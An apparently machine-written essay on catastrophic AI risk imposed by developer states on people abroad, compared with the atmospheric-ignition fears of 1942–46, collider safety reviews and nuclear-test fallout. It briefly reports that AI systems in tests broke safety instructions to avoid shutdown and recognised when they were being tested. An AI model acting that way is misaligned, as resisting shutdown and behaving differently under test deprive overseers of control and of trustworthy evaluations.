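# Catastrophic AI risk as a burden imposed on the whole world by a few states

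## Who runs the risk, who bears it, and what a special claim would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems now write software, answer research-level science questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Several prominent researchers have argued that such systems could cause a catastrophe or help someone cause one. The catastrophes they describe would spread beyond the country where they began. If a terrorist used an American company's model to design a more transmissible virus, people in Lima and Nairobi would die of it as well as people in California.

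The people in Lima and Nairobi did not agree to that risk. Whether this gives them some claim on the rules that set how much risk the companies may run is a question for political philosophy and international law as much as for engineering. The developer states, above all the United States and China, are those whose companies build frontier AI and whose law governs those companies. The exposed populations are the people outside the developer states who bear the risk and cannot vote in those states. The distinction is rough, because residents of China cannot vote out the government that regulates Chinese laboratories, and one voter in California has very little influence over what a private company trains. Still, unlike someone in Lima, both live under a law that can regulate the companies.

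### Where companies build frontier AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, published its preliminary report in July 2026. According to the panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms accounted for 91% of notable models, so companies make many of the decisions about safeguards and release.

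Computing power shows the same pattern. The panel put 75% of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, gives the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) relayed a newer Epoch AI estimate, based on customs records, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* on 28 October 2026. By that estimate, the United States has acquired 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10%, or roughly 82% together. The two estimates measure different things, so they do not show a trend. But in the newer one, the American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the concentration is growing.

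A few other states do have some influence over AI development. One Dutch company, ASML, makes most of the machines that print advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the chips. The panel lists both as single suppliers with at least 80% of a world market. A government that can interrupt such a supply has leverage that Peru and Kenya lack. The panel wrote that most states depend on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt". Even the governments of developer states mostly see only the test data that companies choose to share, though they could pass laws requiring more.

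### How a catastrophe could come about

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts catastrophic AI risks by cause. In misuse, people use AI to do deliberate harm, for instance with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid, without the team of specialists they would once have needed. In misalignment, a system pursues something other than what its makers intended, perhaps because they specified the goal badly or because it behaved well only while it was weak or under test. In systemic risks, governments and economies come to depend on AI until a few owners hold most of the power or people can no longer run things without it. This can happen even if nobody intends harm and no system malfunctions. Competition between developers makes all three kinds of risk more likely because it reduces the time for safety testing.

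Some of the conditions for catastrophic AI risk already exist. The UN panel reports laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and it finds that leading systems are increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said in the United Nations (2026) announcement that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement does not imply any particular probability of such harm.

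An AI catastrophe would be a tail risk, a low-probability outcome with extreme losses. Suppose a dam above a town of 10,000 people has a one in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and drowning them all. That averages ten deaths a year, about as many as a bad stretch of road might cause, but in any given year the dam kills either everyone or no one. Because it looks safe in almost every year, anyone who relies on its record will misjudge the risk.

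Running the dam is also a risk imposition, which is an act that exposes others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. A man who stores fireworks in the cellar of a terraced house imposes a risk on his neighbours every night, even when there is no fire.

The risk of the worst AI catastrophes is also correlated, which means that it would strike everyone who bears it or no one. Suppose 1,000 people cross a lake in separate boats, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of sinking and drowning its passenger. On average one person drowns, and the chance that nobody does is about 37%. If they all take one ferry with the same chance of sinking and drowning everyone aboard, each passenger's risk and the average number of deaths stay the same, but there is a 99.9% chance that nobody drowns and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do.

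### How probable it is

Researchers have no record of past AI catastrophes to count, so they ask experts. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before revising their own. Experts rated only the risks within their competence, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, a rater spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

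The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
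| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive race between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks came out at 10% or more. With new measures, five stayed above 10% (three from the table, plus environmental harm and inequality), and none fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues give several reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Their experts specialize in AI risk and have no proven record as forecasters. Some volunteered through a public form, and people who worry about AI are more likely to volunteer. Research on forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best generalist forecasters do. The definition also covers very different outcomes, so an expert thinking of a $100 billion loss and one thinking of a million deaths put their points in the same column. Adding up the 18 figures would not give the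 chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks overlap, and no one asked the experts to estimate that chance. The panel was also 79% European or North American by location, so at most about a fifth came from Africa, Asia and Latin America combined, although the estimates cover risks to those regions too.

Saeri and colleagues cite far lower figures from forecasting tournaments, ranging from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Part of the gap comes from the definition, because one tournament counted only events with some 800 million deaths. The rest is real disagreement. Experts on the Delphi panel also disagreed with each other, most of all about the extreme end of the scale.

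Any claim the exposed populations might make depends on the risk being real. If there is no chance of an AI catastrophe, the companies impose no such risk on anyone, and complaints from abroad would have to be about jobs, prices or influence. But a risk much lower than the Delphi panel's estimates could still support a claim, since a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths comes to 80,000 deaths on average. Because the estimates are disputed, somebody has to choose which one to act on, and at present the people who choose are in the developer states.

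Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts who is vulnerable and who is responsible. On a five-point scale, they mostly rated AI users and the affected public 4 or 5 for vulnerability, and the affected public only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators got 4 or 5 for responsibility. These ratings support a split between those who bear the risk and those who control it. They don't establish a split between countries, because the experts rated roles, and a bystander in Ohio falls into the same category as one in Ghana. Two further points partly support a split between countries. Saeri and colleagues point out that in aviation and medicine the public is also more exposed than the engineers, but mandatory standards and liability law make up for it. Most legislation on AI, however, works within countries. The UN panel adds that poorer countries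 are more vulnerable to misuse because they have fewer means of coping with it.

### Where a society writes down how much risk it accepts

Developers today mostly test a system for bad behaviour, but finding none does not show that there is none. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a family of methods that would instead produce a quantitative guarantee, in the spirit of the safety cases made for aircraft and nuclear plants. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including uncertainty. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system against the specification, within the world model, and produces a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

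One example is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. The specification requires the system to reject any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or toxin, and it sets a conservative bound on the risk. For each order, the verifier checks whether the risk stays below the bound. If it cannot show this, the laboratory does not make the sequence.

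Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% over 10,000 steps and 37% over a million. The specification is even harder to get right for a system that talks to anyone about anything, because "harm" has no precise boundaries and a capable system may satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Frontier AI has no such guarantee yet. In July 2026 the UN panel wrote that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will keep to their instructions.

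The framework is still useful here because it separates questions that are usually mixed together. Suppose two governments accept the same world model and the same proof that a system has at most a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a million deaths. One government licenses it and the other refuses. They disagree about the specification, which sets out the outcomes a system must not cause and how improbable those outcomes must be. Dalrymple and colleagues define the specification as containing a society's criteria for risk. Ideally, they say, collective deliberation should settle those criteria, with as many people as possible having a say. This leaves open whether the society is the United States or everyone the system could kill.

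A catastrophic-risk specification is a written statement of this sort for the worst outcomes. Its risk limit is the highest probability of those outcomes that it permits, per system or per year. Most developers instead set their own capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards, with no stated probability of harm.

Less obvious decisions also reflect a tolerance for risk. Someone must decide how pessimistic the world model should be where knowledge runs out, and whose injuries the specification covers. The UN panel notes that current models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may miss harms such as fraud through mobile money in East Africa. A developer could meet a specification written for English-speaking users and leave people elsewhere as exposed as before.

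### Five things to claim

A special claim is a claim to more than having one's interests counted. It could be a claim to any of five things, and someone could accept one of these claims and reject the rest.

- **Information.** The developer state must tell the exposed populations what it knows: test results, accidents, estimates of the risk, the specification if there is one. This gives them no power over the decision, though a government that knows what may be coming can at least prepare for it.
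- **A say.** The exposed populations take part in setting the rules, through votes, seats or a right to an answer when they object. They may lose the argument. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had this sort of influence in mind when he warned, as UN News (2026) reported, that people and governments will have less say the further AI advances without shared rules.
- **A risk limit.** The chance of a given catastrophe must stay under a ceiling, however large the benefits of going over it. A developer state could respect such a ceiling without consulting a single foreigner.
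- **A veto.** The system does not go ahead unless those exposed to it, or their governments, agree. If every state had one, a single refusal could stop a technology that all the others wanted.
- **A remedy.** Those who suffer harm receive payment, repair or some other redress. This works for the small boats on the lake. After the ferry goes down there may be no one to claim and no one to pay, so a remedy for the worst catastrophes would have to take the form of something done beforehand.

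Special claims would go beyond the ordinary claim that everyone's interests count. Suppose a scrupulous regulator in Washington gives a death in Lagos exactly the same weight as a death in Ohio. She finds that an AI system's expected benefits, including new medicines for Lagos, outweigh the expected deaths, so she licenses it. She has fully met the ordinary claim. People in Lagos have a special claim if they can still fairly object that nobody told them, asked them or capped the risk to them. Otherwise, their only possible complaint against any regulator is that she weighed the harms and benefits incorrectly.

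A person can take that second view without being callous about foreigners, because counting their interests properly may protect them better than a veto that deprives them of the medicines. Taking part in the decision guarantees the exposed states little by itself, since they could be outvoted every time and still bear the same risk.

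## Physicists' estimates of a risk to everyone, 1942 to 2008

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, appear to have made the first serious study of whether a technology could end life on Earth. In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The group discussed whether the bomb's heat could also make light nuclei fuse, as they do in a hydrogen bomb.

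Teller asked what would happen to the air. Most of it is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Bethe described what followed in a 1991 interview, published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe did a first calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". His result soon satisfied Teller and Oppenheimer. Konopinski later did a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos.

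### Energy gained and energy lost

The surviving public version is a report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dated August 1946, a year after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of 16 July 1945. They compared how fast fusing nitrogen would release energy with how fast the hot air would lose it, at each temperature the air might reach. The air would lose energy mainly through radiation that fast-moving electrons give off when they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes without heating the air nearby. The reaction would die out if the air lost energy faster than fusion supplied it.

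Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version they assumed that nuclei fused every time they touched. Even then, radiation carried away more energy than the reactions released at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The margin shrank as the temperature rose, which they called disquieting. But reaching the worst temperatures would have taken a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, escaping radiation would also take extra energy from the electrons and cool the air faster.

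"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. It left open a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way. It called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. It also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere worldwide. Radioactive fallout did become a worldwide problem in the 1950s.

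The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, mistakenly cites that call for further work as a doubt that the project overrode when it went ahead with Trinity. The report came 13 months after the test. Häggström may still be right that the physicists were less sure in 1945. In October of that year, Teller told Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. But Teller was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, which gave him a reason to place the larger risk in the past.

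In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. Igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and about 20 times more deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, than they contain. So Trinity never exposed anyone to this danger, but in 1945 people outside the project had no way to know that or to check the work of those who said so.

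### The limit attributed to Compton

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in *American Weekly*. She reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. If Compton applied that limit, he accepted up to about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of 2.3 billion people.

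There is little reason to think that he did. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that the 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe gave more than one explanation of the figure. He wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations, and in 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made the number up. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected the article. But Compton died three years after it appeared, so his silence is only moderate evidence. Horgan also gives a different number, one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

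Buck also quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. A Nazi victory was still possible in 1942, but Germany had surrendered two months before the Trinity test.

The Berkeley theorists and Compton knew of the question of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, as did scientists later at Los Alamos, where Fermi jokingly took bets on it before the Trinity test. In Compton's account of Oppenheimer's visit, which Nautilus follows, the two men also discussed the hydrogen in the oceans. According to Buck's article, Compton approved the test himself. Bethe's account mentions no elected official, and wartime secrecy prevented anyone from consulting the public, let alone other countries. In March 1946, before an underwater test, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the case for running even a slight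 risk of this kind looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider.

### The collider reviews

Outsiders had more influence half a century later. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, was built to smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, just before it was due to start, people wrote to magazines and newspapers to ask whether it could destroy the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied in *Scientific American* that such a disaster was "not plausible". However, *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that questions about safety then multiplied in the press. Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

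Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three scenarios in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. The collisions might make a black hole, or shift empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. They focused on the third scenario, strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet. For that to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny lumps would have to last long enough, RHIC would have to be able to make them, and their stable form would have to carry a negative charge. Jaffe and colleagues considered each condition unlikely.

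They also had evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years. By their estimate, the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei in the rays and iron nuclei on its surface, at energies like those of earlier colliders.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. A strangelet made on the Moon would move so fast that it would probably break up before it did any damage, whereas one made in RHIC's head-on collisions might be slow enough to survive. So they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into the gas that forms stars, and the stars would later explode much like supernovae. Because astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years,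 such strangelets must be very rare. The paper therefore put the chance of disaster over RHIC's ten-year run at no more than one in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues noted that this bound also fails if strangelets decay before they reach a star but last long enough to do harm in a laboratory.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, went through two safety reviews. CERN's management commissioned the second from five physicists, four of them from its own theory division. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already caused as many collisions as about 100,000 LHC programmes would. As at RHIC, particles made in the collider could move more slowly than those made by cosmic rays, so a black hole might stay in the Earth instead of flying through it. They expected any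 such black hole to evaporate almost at once. If it did not, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes that came to rest inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and those stars have survived. They concluded there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

The reasons for this confidence had changed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), what physicists had said about safety in 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken. CERN's 2003 review then relied on evaporation, and the 2008 work added the argument from stars. John Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion". This history doesn't show that the LHC was dangerous, but it does give outsiders a reason to allow for mistakes in the argument itself, as *Problems with empirical bounds for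 strangelet production at RHIC* had urged. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that a safety argument contains a serious mistake, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall risk is at least one in 10 million, however small the argument's own estimate.

### How small is small enough?

Kent's main criticism was that nobody had justified the level of risk the reviewers treated as acceptable. He multiplied each bound by the world population at the time, about six billion.

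| Basis of the bound | Highest chance of disaster in ten years | Expected deaths at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Dar and colleagues, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

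Kent argued that the United States would not have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had written that the machine could safely run for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their own bound allowed, a run that long would produce one dangerous strangelet on average. In the first version of the Brookhaven review, the reviewers had described a bound of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and wrote that they did not attempt to decide what limit was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first version.

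These figures are upper bounds, and Kent accepted that the true risk was probably zero. The evidence from supernovae could not rule out an expected toll as high as 120 deaths. The reviewers' theoretical case might have been enough without that evidence, but Kent did not try to judge whether it was.

For comparison, Kent used a British rule for nuclear waste sites, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident until it was below one in a million per year. Such an accident might kill about five people. Scaled up to an accident that would kill everyone on Earth, the same standard gives a limit of about one in a million billion per year. Kent allowed that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but the laboratories had called the risk negligible, which is different from saying it was worth taking.

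A one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN group that studied RHIC, called this kind of multiplication "absurd". Häggström objects more carefully, comparing it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Once the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny probability of it outweighs every other consideration. If the calculation counts 10¹⁶ possible future people, a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the 8,000 expected deaths become 10 billion. With Bostrom's larger estimates, even a one in 10³⁰ chance becomes intolerable, and Häggström thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe. He therefore gives the 8,000 serious weight but does not treat it as decisive.

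Kent's reply assumes, as standard risk analysis does, that a gamble is at least as bad as its average outcome, and that a disaster that kills many people is at least as bad, per death, as one that kills a single person. On these assumptions, a one in 50 million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Someone can reject this conclusion by preferring the gamble, in which almost certainly nobody dies. But the comparison with Pascal is much weaker if only living people count, because the loss then cannot exceed 8 billion deaths. A one in 10³⁰ chance of that loss adds practically no expected deaths, while a one in a million chance adds 8,000.

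Expected deaths are the same whether or not the people at risk consented. Kent came closer to objecting to the lack of consent when he discussed the "asteroid test", which some people at Brookhaven and CERN had considered. Under this test, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not justify this by citing the number who die naturally. He wanted laboratories to keep to limits agreed in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

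### Why AI is harder to assess

The physicists each faced a decision with a clear date, when somebody would set off the bomb or switch on the machine, whereas several AI companies keep releasing new systems. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, expected companies to play a larger part in new technologies than they did in the wartime bomb programmes. Häggström shows why a limit on the risk from each system has to come with a limit on the total. Suppose each release carries a 2% chance of extinction, which is the most the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept from AI development as a whole (his "Faust parameter"). After 35 releases, the chance that one of them had killed everyone would be above 50%.

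AI also has no equivalent of the nitrogen calculation, because no known law connects how a company trains a model to the chance that the model will escape control or help someone make a pathogen. That chance also depends partly on what users decide to do. Nor is there natural evidence comparable to the Moon's survival of cosmic-ray collisions. Häggström points to OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which judged that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own and called for further research. He finds this eerily similar to the end of the ignition report. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could reason from known physics and exaggerate every uncertain quantity in the direction of danger, whereas OpenAI was judging a system whose abilities nobody could calculate in advance.

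This difference directly affects people outside the developer states. A physicist in Lima could check the argument about the Moon from published data without Brookhaven's help, but she cannot check a company's claim about a frontier model without data that the company controls.

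## Fallout from atmospheric nuclear tests, 1954 to 1974

Atmospheric nuclear tests put radioactive material into the food and bodies of people everywhere. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) counted 543 atmospheric explosions by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China between 1945 and 1980, with a combined force of 440 megatons, or 440 million tonnes of TNT. It was unclear whether Trinity or the colliders could cause a catastrophe at all, but fallout did expose people to radiation. People who had no part in the tests asked the testers to stop.

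### How a test in one place exposed everyone

When a bomb explodes at ground level, about half of its radioactive debris lands within a few thousand kilometres. The cloud from a small explosion mostly stays in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where rain soon washes it out. A bomb of a megaton or more pushes much of its debris into the stratosphere, which begins about 9 kilometres up near the poles and 17 kilometres up near the equator. No rain falls there, so fine particles drift around the world and sink slowly. UNSCEAR estimated that they took a little over a year, on average, to reach the ground. They came down fastest in spring and most heavily in the middle latitudes. Until the mid-1960s, about five times as much long-lived fallout landed in the northern hemisphere as in the southern, because most tests took place in the north.

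Who was exposed to a radioactive substance depended on how long it lasted. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity in eight days, so most of it decays before it can come down from the stratosphere, and it is mainly a danger to people downwind. Cows and goats eat it on the grass and pass it into their milk, and it collects in the thyroid gland of anyone who drinks the milk. Among 3,545 people who lived near the Nevada test site, the five whose thyroid doses were more than 30 times the group's average all drank milk from a family goat.

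Strontium-90 has a half-life of 29 years, so little of it decays during a year in the stratosphere. The body treats it like calcium and stores it in bones and teeth. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a 1961 study found it building up in the teeth of children around St. Louis, Missouri, far from the Nevada test site.

Carbon-14 lasts much longer still, with a half-life of about 5,700 years. It forms when neutrons from the bomb strike nitrogen in the air. Plants absorb it as carbon dioxide, and people take it in through food. Von Hippel (2022) explains in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* that the tests raised the natural level by only about 2%. But carbon-14 will stay in food for thousands of years, so it accounts for most of the total dose. UNSCEAR estimated in 1982 that 90% of the carbon-14 dose would come after 2050.

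Doses are measured in sieverts, a unit that accounts for how much damage each kind of radiation does to the body. A millisievert (mSv) is a thousandth of a sievert. The world average dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 mSv in 1963, after two years of very large tests. UNSCEAR's older estimate of natural background radiation, which the IAEA breaks down by source, is 2.4 mSv a year. UNSCEAR's latest estimate, reported in ARPANSA's *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report*, is about 3.0 mSv. At its peak, fallout therefore added about 4 or 5% to the average natural dose, though some groups received far more.

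| Who was exposed | Dose |
|---|---|
| World average from fallout, 1963 | 0.11 mSv |
| Natural background, each year | 2.4 to 3.0 mSv |
| Most exposed people in French Polynesia, in the year after a French test | 1 to 5 mSv |
| Utrik atoll, after the Castle Bravo test of 1954 | 100 mSv |
| American servicemen on Rongerik atoll, same test | 800 mSv |
| Rongelap atoll, same test | 1,900 mSv |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, same test | 1,700 to 6,000 mSv |

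The figures for Castle Bravo cover only radiation from outside the body, and not what people breathed in or swallowed.

### From a small dose to a large number of deaths

Nobody can observe the harm from 0.11 mSv, so estimates of deaths from worldwide fallout rest on the linear no-threshold assumption, under which harm is proportional to dose and no dose is completely safe. If one sievert gives a person a 10% chance of cancer, a thousandth of a sievert gives a 0.01% chance. Total harm then depends only on the combined dose, whether a few people receive large doses or many people receive small ones. Scientists can therefore add up everyone's doses, in person-sieverts, and multiply by the risk per sievert.

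In 1963, fallout gave the world's 3.2 billion or so people an average dose of 0.11 mSv, or roughly 350,000 person-sieverts in total. The US National Academies estimated in 2006 that each sievert, received slowly, carries a 5 to 20% risk of cancer, and that about half of such cancers are fatal. At that rate, the 1963 dose alone would cause between 18,000 and 70,000 cancers, though the average person's added risk of cancer was between one in 180,000 and one in 45,000.

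Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made an early estimate of the total. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, the work began in 1957, when Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, asked him for a propaganda article denouncing the American "clean bomb", a hydrogen bomb meant to leave less radioactive debris. But Sakharov took the subject more seriously. Fusion, like fission, releases neutrons, so even a perfectly clean bomb would make carbon-14, as would every Soviet bomb.

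In *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, Sakharov (1958) calculated that one megaton would give each person alive over the following millennia a total of 0.00075 roentgen, an older unit of radiation dose. He assumed a future population of 30 billion and about three serious cases of harm per 10,000 roentgens, counting hereditary disease, cancer and weakened immunity. Multiplying the three numbers gave about 6,600 victims per megaton, spread over some 8,000 years. Including strontium and caesium raised the figure to about 10,000. He estimated that tests up to that time had totalled 50 megatons, which meant 500,000 victims, and he thought a million was possible.

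Later work supports the size of this estimate more than its details. Von Hippel scaled up Sakharov's carbon-14 figure to all 440 megatons and estimated that about 3 million people would be seriously harmed. He then combined UNSCEAR's estimate of the total carbon-14 dose, 26 million person-sieverts, with the National Academies' cancer risks, and got 1.3 to 5.2 million cancers. If half of these cancers are fatal, they would cause 650,000 to 2.6 million deaths. Von Hippel's two totals agree partly by luck, because Sakharov assumed three times as many future people as UNSCEAR did but a lower risk of cancer. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear testing from decades ago continues to kill and devastate communities* gives at least two million cancer deaths and a similar number from heart attacks and strokes.

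All these figures would be far too high if very small doses do less harm than the linear assumption implies. If doses below some threshold do no harm at all, the worldwide toll could be close to zero, and nearly all the victims would be people who lived near the test sites or downwind of them. Sakharov rejected a threshold because a single ionisation can alter a gene. Researchers cannot settle the question directly from health data, because a few million extra cancers over thousands of years would be undetectable among those from other causes. Sakharov's estimate also included hereditary damage, but none has been demonstrated even among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Burning fossil fuels has also diluted the carbon-14 in the air with ordinary carbon, which neither Sakharov nor UNSCEAR allowed for.

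### Castle Bravo and the first demands to stop

The United States tested nuclear bombs at Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands. It governed the islands as a UN trust territory, which meant it had promised the UN to look after the people who lived there. The Marshallese had no vote in American elections. On 1 March 1954, local time, in a test called Castle Bravo, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb more than 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

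Within hours, ash fell on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Ailinginae, about 200 kilometres away. In Te Ao Māori News' *Marshall Islands nuclear legacy threatens Pacific communities decades later* (2026), Danity Laukon, whose mother grew up on Utrik, describes children who mistook the ash for snow and played in it. Their skin burned and their hair fell out. The United States evacuated the islanders over the next few days and also began Project 4.1, a secret study of what the radiation did to them. Documents declassified in 1994 showed that officials knew the test had contaminated many more atolls than they had admitted.

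In April 1954 a group of Marshallese petitioned the UN Trusteeship Council, which supervised trust territories. They asked for an immediate end to the tests in their islands, which was close to claiming a veto. If the tests were judged absolutely necessary for the good of everyone in the world, they asked the United States to move people to safety first, teach them how to protect themselves, and pay for what they lost. The Council recommended precautions and let the tests continue. By 1958 the United States had carried out 67 tests in the islands. The Marshall Islands delegation again complained about the Trusteeship Council's decision at the UN Human Rights Council in October 2026, according to Tamil Guardian's *Marshall Islands still waiting for justice 80 years after US nuclear tests* (2026).

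The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat. Its 23 crew members spent two weeks sailing home with the ash on deck, and all of them fell ill. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The news set off a large protest movement in Japan, where people also worried about contaminated fish.

India was much further from the test sites, but on 2 April 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed in parliament a "standstill agreement" on test explosions while disarmament talks continued. He also asked the states that made the weapons to publish what they knew of the effects. India had no nuclear weapons and was allied to neither side, so Nehru could speak for countries that would be exposed to the fallout but had no part in the arms race that produced it. The standstill did not happen, but in 1955 the UN General Assembly partly met the demand for information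 by setting up UNSCEAR to collect and assess radiation measurements.

More than 9,000 scientists in dozens of countries also called for an international agreement to end nuclear tests, in a petition that the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the UN in January 1958. They argued that every added amount of radiation damages health all over the world. Later that year Pauling estimated that the carbon-14 from 30 megatons of tests would cause 55,000 children to be born with gross physical or mental defects.

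### The defence that the risk was small and bought security

Defenders of testing correctly pointed out that cosmic rays alone gave people larger doses than fallout did. Natural background radiation is about 1.7 mSv a year in Australia, so moving from there to a place with the world average adds roughly 12 times the dose that fallout gave people in 1963. Few people would let that difference decide where they live.

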